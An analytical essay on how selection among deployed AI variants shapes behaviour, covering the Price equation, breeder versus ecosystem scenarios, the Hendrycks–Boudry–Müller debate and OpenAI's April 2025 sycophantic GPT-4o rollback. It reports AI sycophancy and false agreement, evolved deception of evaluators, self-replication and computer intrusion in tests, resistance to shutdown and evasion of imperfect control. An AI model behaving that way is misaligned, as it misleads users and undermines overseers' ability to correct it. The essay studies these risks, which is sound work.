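# Selection pressures on deployed AI systems, and which of them evolution experiments should reproduce

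## What a selection regime is

A selection regime is the full set of rules, intended or not, that determines which variants of an AI system stay in use and multiply. A company that runs a chatbot compares several versions of it, gives some more use and retires others. Customers move between rival products, and programmers download public models, alter them and publish the results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this sorting as an evolutionary process in which humans select among algorithms and human preferences shape how machine behaviour evolves.

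Suppose two versions of a chatbot, A and B, each handle half of a company's conversations, and B gets more thumbs-ups from users than A. The next week, the company sends B a larger share of the traffic. The average answer on the service has now changed because more answers come from B, although nobody has altered either version. If B also agrees more often with users who are wrong, users now get more false agreement, even if nobody at the company ever looked at it.

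### Variation, heredity and unequal propagation

The case has everything that evolution by natural selection requires. Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ; different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. The principles don't require genes. Lewontin pointed out that the correlation could come from culture as well as from chromosomes, and that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. Selection can also happen without scarcity, as when one of two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth divides faster than the other.

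Later authors loosened the third principle. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explains that the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone leaves. The usual conditions are therefore variation, heredity and unequal propagation. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Pressures* (AI Safety Book) argues that AI development will probably satisfy all three.

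Variation means at least two variants that behave differently. They may be checkpoints (states of a model saved at different points in its training), system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) or fine-tuned copies (models trained a little further for a purpose). Engineers design many of these differences, but they still count as variation. Godfrey-Smith allows that Darwinian evolution can run on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the outcome.

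Heredity requires a heritable unit, something that is passed on with its differences intact. For an AI system this can be the weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour), an adapter (a small file of changes to the weights), a prompt, a stored memory or program code. Only differences in the heritable unit can build up. If a company moves a successful prompt to a newer model, it keeps what the prompt did but loses whatever was peculiar to the old weights. Copies of files are usually exact, but heredity doesn't require exact copies. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals. A new model that learns from its predecessor's answers can meet that standard without sharing any of its weights.

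The unequal propagation here is B's larger share of traffic. A variant's fitness is how many copies or how much use it gets in the next round, relative to its rivals. A company that only deletes the worse of two versions is a borderline case. Biologists call the equivalent culling, and Godfrey-Smith mostly sides with those who consider it part of evolution by natural selection but not enough on its own. Engineers complete the cycle when they build the next version from the survivor.

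These conditions are the same whether or not a person does the choosing. There is a separate dispute over how much the risk depends on whether humans control the copying, as breeders do, or an open environment determines survival without them.

### Selection and training

Training adjusts a model's weights step by step towards outputs that score better, while selection changes how common each variant is without changing the variants themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes both processes in a mathematical model of a population whose environment suddenly changes. The population's average behaviour can shift because the shares of different lineages change, because a lineage learns and passes on what it learned, or both.

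Their simulation starts with one individual in 10,000 behaving in the way that suits the new environment. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth that the population loses through its outdated behaviour. If the other individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, it takes about 22. Most of the delay under selection alone occurs because well-adapted individuals are rare at first, and selection can only multiply what already exists. If the population had no such individual and no mutation to produce one, selection would never make the new behaviour spread.

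Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection and gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, from one equation. As the variants in a population converge towards a single point, the statistical slope of fitness on a trait becomes the gradient that a training algorithm follows. In practice, a developer who trains a model must supply a score for its outputs, while selection needs only some rule that gives certain variants more copies, even if nobody has written down or noticed the trait that the rule rewards.

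A product can undergo both training and selection. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model told users what they wanted to hear, validating doubts and fuelling anger. Training was part of the cause. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward. But OpenAI also compared the trained model with the version already in use, and chose the new one because its test results were positive, although some experts were uneasy about its style. Three days later OpenAI began to bring the older version back, which was selection again, in the other direction. A better reward would have addressed the training, but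 not a launch rule that passes sycophantic models whenever they test well.

### The Price equation

A formula that the American scientist George Price published in the early 1970s separates the two channels exactly. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each variant, z̄ is its average across the population, and w is fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The change in z̄ is the sum of two terms. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when variants with more of the trait have higher fitness. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average change within variants from one round to the next, weighted by fitness, and it includes changes caused by retraining.

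A variant with share q of the population and trait value z has share qw and trait value z + Δz in the next round. The new average trait value is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all variants, and subtracting the old average, the sum of qz, gives the change. The sum of qwΔz is the transmission term. The rest, the sum of qwz minus the sum of qz, is the covariance of w and z, because the average of w is 1.

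In a numerical version of the two-chatbot example, version A agrees with a false statement 10% of the time and version B 30% of the time. Each has half the traffic, so the average is 20%. Relative to present share, B gets 1.2 units of use in the next round for every 1.0 that A gets. Dividing these by their mean, 1.1, gives scaled fitnesses of 0.909 for A and 1.091 for B. The selection term is (0.5 × 0.909 × 10) + (0.5 × 1.091 × 30) − 20, or about 0.9 percentage points. Nobody has retrained either version, so the transmission term is zero and the average rises from 20% to 20.9%.

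If B keeps the same advantage, the figures develop as follows.

| Round | B's share of traffic | Average false agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 27.2% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 29.5% |

The rise slows because the covariance depends on how much variation is left, and B's success uses up that variation. Selection between these two versions can never push the average past 30%. To get a higher average, someone has to introduce a new variant.

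Suppose instead that the company compares A and B for a week and then gives all the traffic to the winner, B. Scaled fitness is now 0 for A and 2 for B, the selection term is 10 points, and the average is 30% after one decision. Under this winner-takes-all rule, B replaces A completely even if its lead was tiny, as long as the company accepts that lead as a win.

Gardner insists that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. It would still hold if users grew tired of flattery in the third week and B's advantage vanished; the ten-round figure also assumes that they don't. The equation does show that selection can occur while the average stays flat, although a flat average is commonly read as the absence of selection. If engineers retrained both versions after the first round so that each agreed falsely 0.9 percentage points less often, the average would stay at 20% while B kept gaining.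 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, the philosopher Samir Okasha counts such a population as undergoing natural selection even though it does not evolve.

### Correlated response

The covariance does not depend on why B is popular. Users may enjoy the agreement, or they may like B because it answers faster, with the false agreement an accidental result of the same round of training. The average rises to 20.9% either way. In the second case, the rise is a correlated response, which is a change in a trait that nobody selected but that is linked to one somebody did. Speed and agreement are linked because they depend on the same file of weights, so anyone who copies the model for its speed also copies its tendency to agree.

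The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If flattery spreads only because it is linked to speed, and engineers can build a fast version that does not flatter, selecting for speed will no longer favor flattery. But that version will lose if users reward the flattery itself.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a correlated response in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, differing only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. In one market, every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong, and every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. Agents whose balance fell below zero disappeared, and each was replaced by an agent with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens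 to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Language models do long multiplication better when they write out the steps, and surviving prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" told them not to.

The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so strategy cannot explain the result. The link between token use and accuracy comes from the underlying model. The two traits correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the study, and nearly as strongly among agents that had survived purely by luck.

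### Six questions for describing a regime

Gardner identifies four elements in any process of selection: the unit, the set of rivals it belongs to, the character, and the fitness that the character covaries with. Selection on deployed AI systems needs a fuller description, because their fitness often depends on someone's decision, which is based on a number that someone produced. Answering six questions provides that description.

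1. Who selects? The selector may be a product team, users, buyers, people who download models, or a budget that runs out.
2. What does the selector copy? The answer names the heritable unit, and with it the differences that can accumulate.
3. What does the selector measure? The fitness measure is the number the selector acts on, such as the thumbs-up rate, downloads or profit. Where there is a bankruptcy rule, an account balance does the job and nobody needs to look at it.
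4. Where do new variants come from? Engineers may design them, strangers may fine-tune them, or a language model may reword them at random. The supply sets the pace. In Lo and Zhao's simulation, agents that also tried out one variant of themselves per generation adapted in 6.2 generations, and with ten variants in 3.9. When the evaluation aims at the wrong target, more variants bring the wrong behaviour sooner.
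5. How strong is selection, and how often does it happen? A 1.2-fold advantage applied weekly and a single winner-takes-all decision can end in nearly the same place, but the gradual version leaves ten weeks in which someone might notice.
6. Who bears the harm that the measure misses? A user who catches the chatbot in a false agreement may leave, and the harm then counts against the variant. A user who acts on bad advice a month after giving it a thumbs-up has already voted for it, and a third party never votes.

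The last question also limits how widely a reassuring result from Lo and Zhao applies. In their model, a population with a faulty evaluator eventually recovers, because natural selection acts on real outcomes and favours the lineage that was right all along. Recovery can be extremely slow when the faulty target is close to the true one. It also requires survival to depend on real outcomes, whereas a chatbot's traffic may depend on thumbs-ups alone.

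### Laboratory evolution and model organisms

In a laboratory evolution experiment, researchers set up a population of variants, fix the rule for survival and copying, and record how the population changes over many generations. Researchers had already done this with RNA molecules in test tubes before Lewontin wrote. The study by Pilgrim and colleagues is an experiment of this kind. Its advantage over observing a real market is that the researchers could also run a neutral condition, with copying and variation but random survival.

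The random-survival control was needed because accuracy drifted upward even without selection, from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that a language model told to vary a prompt tends to make it more careful. In a second market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, and part of that rise may be due to the same drift. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, so selection had to overcome the drift. Its effect therefore looks larger when measured against the control's 67% than against the starting 37%.

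A model organism of misalignment, by contrast, is an AI model with some behaviour its developers would not want, which researchers build or find in order to study how the behaviour arises and whether they can remove it. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) gives a similar definition. In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the work to studying a disease in mice. The founding post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023), argued that the work was needed because there was hardly any strong empirical evidence on the most worrying failures, such as models that trick their training process or their operators. One reader who commented on the post doubted that such models, at least the early ones, would reveal much about how things go outside the lab.

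Much of that doubt concerns the regime. Pilgrim and colleagues started both markets with the same model, ancestral prompt and questions, but accuracy ended at 94% in one and 10% in the other, depending on who paid for what. Their finding about payment rules applies to real agents only where real buyers pay in a similar way. They call their tasks and market rules "simple but not realistic", and note that poor performers seem less likely to succeed where someone verifies the work, but in many settings nobody verifies it.

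For a model organism, the selection regime is a possible cause of the misbehavior being studied. Researchers who train deception directly into a model can learn what it looks like and which interventions remove it, but they learn much less about whether ordinary commercial choices would produce it. A model that became deceptive because an experimenter kept whichever version got the most thumbs-ups would be evidence on that question, provided the experimenter's rule resembled one that some company uses.

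## Whether deployed AI is bred or naturally selected

A company that keeps whichever chatbot gets more thumbs-ups acts roughly like a dog breeder, because people set the standard and decide which variants have successors. This is called a breeder scenario, or domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody controls the copying, and systems spread through their own ability to do so. Both scenarios satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Writers disagree about which one competition between AI products resembles, and about how much we can infer from the answer about what those products will become.

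### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by arguing that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users want different things from their agents. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, and developers imitate whatever sells. Being useful helps an agent spread, and so does merely appearing useful.

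In the second premise, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps an agent's own information propagate, often at the expense of others, and it requires no intention. According to Hendrycks, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. This broad definition makes the premise easier to defend but the conclusion less alarming than it sounds, because much ordinary software would also count as selfish.

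The worrying cases arise when competition favors agents with fewer constraints. Suppose one company instructs its agent not to break the law and a rival instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus a few illegal ones, which it may seldom use but which give it an advantage when it does. Managers who have gone months without correcting an agent also drop the checks to save money, and firms that keep them lose ground. Hendrycks concludes that careful developers can't solve the problem by themselves, because less careful ones will build agents that outcompete theirs.

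This account mostly leaves out the people who buy and employ the agents. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected within weeks that Hendrycks had no clear model of human choices in a decentralised process. People can use contracts to get work out of an AI, as they do with human agents, and if AIs shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them. The advantage of the agent with the looser instructions likewise depends on how often its owner or a court catches it, and on what happens to its sales afterwards.

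### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" between its first premise and its second. The first premise needs only the minimal definition, which also covers a farmer choosing a bull to breed. The evidence for the second comes from animals that no breeder produced, such as lions that kill rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young. Hendrycks had treated the difference between natural and artificial selection as having little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is crucial to which traits selection will produce.

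To make the point precise, they use what Godfrey-Smith, in a later book, called Darwinian spaces. Evolution by natural selection comes in degrees, and a population's position in the space depends on several dimensions:

- how faithfully copying preserves differences;
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a variant make small changes to its success;
- how far success depends on a variant's own features, as opposed to luck.

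Animals are close to the paradigm case of natural selection, since their mutations are small and random and their lines of descent are separate. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves but do not mutate. AI development is also some way from the paradigm. Companies borrow one another's techniques, which mixes the lines of descent, and a new model may be a wholesale redesign. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially when they choose between variants.

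Breeders have made many dog breeds meek by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. Developers likewise have reasons to weed out AI systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking. Commercial competition need not prevent this, since companies can compete on safety, as airlines have. The security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

The airline example holds under conditions that Boudry and Friederich list, including strict regulation, liability laws and customers who want safety. A plane crash is also easier to notice than bad advice from a chatbot, so the comparison works best for harms that are large, visible and easy to trace.

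Boudry and Friederich also caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Their argument therefore rebuts only the prediction that competition will by default give AI systems a drive to preserve themselves and dominate, not the prediction that competition will produce harmful systems.

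They also concede a conditional version of Hendrycks's conclusion. If AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, many generations of selection could produce agents that resist being switched off. An accident or a rogue actor might start such a process. Even then, they consider the outcome uncertain, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of being shaped by blind selection.

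### Milk yield and cognitive capacity

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed the subject in PNAS. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they call the two scenarios "breeder" and "ecosystem", and warn that in ecosystems selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a digital world more than 30 years old in which self-replicating programs competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved there that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

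The three authors consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but they doubt that AI breeders can stay in control as cattle breeders have. Animal and plant breeders selected traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on their ability to control reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, includes the figure that illustrates this argument.

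This is a claim about a correlated response, in which loss of control would increase because it is linked to the capability that developers want. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control. This proves that the link isn't universal. But chess programs get better only at chess, whereas customers want AI agents that can write code, use other software and persuade people, which are abilities an escape would require. It is a separate question whether more capable models are also more inclined to use their abilities against their owners. On this, Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who observes that successive models have scored better on alignment tests. Those scores are encouraging to the extent that models behave the same way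 when nobody is testing them.

Müller and colleagues make another argument that doesn't depend on intelligence, which is that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A developer may therefore select for docility, and someone at a later stage may undo that. Platforms may favour whatever holds attention or evades filters, adversaries may want offensive capability, and markets can reward an early release over a safe one.

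### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry's essay also appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and he condensed it into a commentary for PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and *What Does AI Want?* is Boudry's response.

**Many breeders.** The PNAS paper accused Boudry and Friederich of assuming centralised control. It argued that where anyone can copy and alter a model, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that many people with different tastes can still be breeders. Thousands of uncoordinated farmers produced the medieval crop varieties, often without intending to. He adds that diverse preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one type, such as a selfish one.

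The Price equation can test that last step. If each group of users k controls a share aₖ of next round's use, overall fitness is the weighted average of the fitnesses that the groups assign, and the selection term is the weighted average of their separate covariances:

Cov(w, z) = Σ aₖ Cov(wₖ, z)

Suppose half the users reward formal chatbots and half reward chatty ones, so that the covariance between reward and formality is +4 points in one half and −4 in the other. These cancel out, and average formality doesn't change. If both halves also slightly reward false agreement, with a covariance of +1 point each, it rises by 1 point per round. Splitting the users into separate markets, as with dog breeds, would let formality diverge, but false agreement would rise in both. Diversity among selectors therefore protects against traits they disagree on, but not against a weakness most of them share.

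Boudry accepts that downstream selectors can breed harmful systems, such as ones that bait users into engagement, and compares these selectors to tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. The harm comes from a human desire for profit, and calling the product "selfish" explains nothing further, just as it explains nothing to say that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

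This seems right as a point about words, but it is less helpful for prediction, because a person who selects for engagement has chosen the goal without necessarily choosing the behaviour that achieves it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, for example, the token price made agents worse at arithmetic. Human purposes explain the price, but predicting the mistakes requires knowing how the traits were linked.

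The PNAS paper cites deceptive behaviour in existing models as a reason to doubt that selectors can tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks that in most of these cases the model is continuing a story. When given a scenario about a rogue AI, it writes what a rogue AI would do. He would count deception as evolved only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and if deceptiveness were heritable and an advantage in the environment where selection actually takes place. He thinks it is currently a disadvantage, because laboratories retrain models that exhibit it. In the later essay, Boudry goes further and says that how well a deployed language model deceives anyone has no effect on its future propagation.

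The standard is good, but the further claim is too strong. When a company compares two versions by user ratings, a falsehood that earns a thumbs-up does increase how much its version is used in the next round. Retraining counteracts this only when somebody detects the deception. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each lineage receives. In terms of selection, this is a breeder scenario. Harris shows that if fitness is the sum of genuine usefulness and success at deceiving evaluators, systems that maximise fitness will evolve both.

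The result also bears on Boudry and Friederich's objection that hiding selfish aims from breeders can't explain where those aims came from, because an AI must already have them to hide them. Harris's systems need no hidden aims, because they don't adjust their designs to human behaviour. The designs that happen to fool evaluators receive more computing power. But the result is a theorem about an idealised population, and convergence on maximum fitness requires two further assumptions, that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Without them, fitness can fall towards zero. Neither side names a real lineage that meets Boudry's standard. Müller and colleagues say the origin of deception is not decisive, since deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training.

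**Rare failures.** They also argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its phenotype, meaning its behavior, and that such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. The same model would fail about 100 times a day if it handled ten million conversations daily.

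Boudry answers that breeders selected on phenotype for millennia without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already admitted that this sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. The history shows that selection can work even when breeders do not understand the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a farmer who grew a bad potato could throw out the plant, whereas a company may copy one set of weights to all its users before anyone discovers the first failure.

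**How near the danger is.** Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is urgent, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry stresses that AI has undergone little selection for independent survival. The PNAS paper had raised the question of whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a vast history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been under domestication. The reply was that the comparison was about prevention: people knew the routes by which animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

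Müller and colleagues examine which abilities a system still lacks before it could reproduce unaided, while Boudry considers how many generations of selection would have to follow before it became dangerous in the way wild organisms are. A system could have all of these abilities without having gone through that selection. Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for evasion. Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

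Boudry is closer to Müller and colleagues on policy than the tone suggests, since he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. But they invoke the precautionary principle, which he rejects as a general rule because it ignores what is lost by giving up a useful technology. He blames the principle for deaths from the air pollution of fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced.

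### Five properties and three hard cases

Eight days after that reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out that regulators can't apply the breeder–ecosystem distinction until someone defines it in measurable terms. They proposed checking whether a deployment contains a working evolutionary loop, and named five properties to look for. The table applies these properties to three cases where the distinction works badly.

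| Property | Hobbyists who share altered models | Automated product pipeline | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or creation of new instances | No, people make the copies | Yes, on the company's servers | Yes, inside a sandbox |
| Heritable persistence | Weights and adapters | System prompts | The agents' code |
| A source of variation | Fine-tuning and merging | A language model rewords prompts | A language model rewrites agents |
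| Selection pressure | Popularity with other users | Retention | Scores on coding benchmarks |
| Access to an environment | Varies by user | Whatever tools the product has | Restricted |

The hobbyists are breeders by Boudry's definition, since a person decides on every copy, but no person or firm controls the whole population. This fits Darwin's category of "unconscious" selection, which he placed between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and which Boudry and Friederich mention in passing. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. The case for docility relies on selectors with foresight, and unconscious selectors use very little.

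In the automated pipeline, software rewrites a chatbot's system prompt every night, divides users among the versions and retires those with poor retention. This is also a breeder scenario, because people chose the measure and can switch the pipeline off. It also has at least four of Rana and Singh's properties, and all five if the chatbot can use outside tools. People used foresight only once, when they chose retention as the measure. After that, no one needs to read the winning prompts until a problem becomes obvious. OpenAI's reversal of its sycophantic update in April 2025 is evidence that human selectors correct mistakes, but in that case the change in the model's manner was conspicuous and people were paying attention.

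The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on benchmarks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, partly because the system also improves its own ability to write code. Boudry classifies it as breeding because humans chose the benchmarks, SWE-bench (software bugs to fix) and Polyglot (programming exercises). Both views are partly right because, as in Harris's model, people control which lineages receive resources but have no direct control over the designs that the agents propose. Harris suggests that objective criteria, such as performance on a defined computational task, may reduce the danger of deception, since there is no human judge to impress. But such criteria would not stop an unwanted trait from spreading if it helped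 an agent fix bugs.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merges. They want fixed limits too, including bans on unsupervised self-deployment and autonomous acquisition of cloud computing. Lineage records would also help researchers meet Boudry's standard for evolved deception, which requires showing which variant descended from which and whether the deceptive ones left more descendants.

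### The facts that decide the matter

A regime is a breeder scenario if some person could stop the copying. Whether that person would have a reason to stop it depends on whether the harmful trait is visible before the next round of copying and whether it lowers the variant's score on the measure in use. A laboratory that inspects each release by hand and a pipeline that promotes prompts overnight are both breeders, yet the same trait could die out in one and become dominant in the other. When there are many selectors, the outcome also depends on what their preferences have in common. When the selected trait is general ability, how strongly it is linked to the capacity and the tendency to evade control is an open empirical question.

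People can become less able to stop AI from being copied, even if no AI system escapes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who either maintain skills that don't depend on AI or rely on AI entirely. In normal generations the independent people have slightly fewer offspring, but when AI fails, only they reproduce. The rarer these failures are, and the more independence reduces the number of offspring, the more selection favours reliance and the less able people become to restrict the copying of AI. Human generations are far too long for this to matter soon, but companies have much the same incentive, and within one budget cycle they can imitate a rival that has dismissed its human reviewers.

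## How developers choose between versions of a model

The argument that AI developers act like breeders assumes that they examine models before copying them. How well they do this depends on their procedure for choosing which candidate model to release. OpenAI described its procedure in May 2025, after releasing a sycophantic model.

### The release pipeline

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. To make an update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one model. That model first learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses that are scored using several reward signals. Training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

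The finished candidate has to get past a series of filters.

| Filter | What OpenAI looks at | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of separate training changes | Whether each change helps by itself | Each looked beneficial |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
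| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No launch test for sycophancy existed |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Monitoring after launch | Early usage and feedback | Rollback began on the third day |

In an A/B test, the company randomly splits users between two versions and compares the versions on chosen metrics. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions.

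A filter exerts selection only if somebody acts on its result, so the filters differed in strength. A bad result on the main safety evaluations could stop a launch, but OpenAI used its measures of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. The spot checks produced opinions, which managers could weigh against the numbers or ignore.

### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company compared new versions of GPT-4o. Engineers had created many versions, each with a slightly different recipe. The company narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some of its users. A version that staff called HH stood out. According to four employees,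 users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The rate of return had by then become an important measure at the company.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disliked HH because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The company deserves more blame if it overruled a precise warning than if it overruled a vague one. In both accounts, it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' concerns.

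The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so when he complained publicly about the last couple of updates. But GG had also brought gains in maths, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose them by going back further. The sycophancy survived the rollback because it came in the same weights as abilities the company valued, which makes it an example of a correlated response in a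 real product.

The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These cases alone can't show how many of the crises a less flattering version would have prevented.

### What training did and what selection did

Training produced the flattery. Besides the reward based on user ratings, OpenAI suspects that changes to memory and data contributed. OpenAI then selected which of the trained versions to release to everyone.

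If GG agreed with false statements 20% of the time, the finalists averaged 26%, and HH scored 32%, then training would account for six points of the rise and the choice of HH from among the finalists for the other six. These figures are invented. OpenAI has not published real ones, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the damage selection caused.

Training and selection relied on overlapping evidence. Thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward and also one of the metrics in the A/B test. A model trained to please raters will tend to get good ratings in the test, whatever else training has changed, so the A/B test was a poor check on the reward. OpenAI overruled the expert testers, who offered more independent evidence.

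Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help more with flattery that users tire of than with flattery they keep enjoying.

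### What an A/B test can detect

Even a careful A/B test is much better at finding common benefits than rare harms. Statisticians plan such a test around two error rates. With 5% significance, two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of 20. With 80% power, a real difference of the size the company is looking for will show up in four tests out of five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates to be told apart, the number of users needed for each version is approximately

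n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

A product team that hopes to raise retention, the share of users who come back after a set number of days, from 40% to 41% needs about 38,000 users per version, because the bracketed term is 0.482 and the squared difference is 0.0001. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 under the old version and two in 10,000 under the new one, the test needs about 235,000 users per version. The bracketed term falls to 0.0003, but the squared difference falls proportionally further, to 0.00000001.

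If one version harms one user in 10,000 and another harms two, the test the team planned for retention should find about four harmed users in one group and eight in the other. By the same formula, the test has only about a one-in-five chance of a significant result. The rate of harm would have to more than quadruple for the test to detect the increase four times out of five. Yet with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, the doubling would harm 50,000 more people.

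The usual rule also favours the new version when there is little evidence, because a harm that isn't statistically significant doesn't block the launch. A company could instead launch only if the data rule out a doubling of the harm. If the new version were no worse than the old one, the test would need about 157,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but not for most start-ups.

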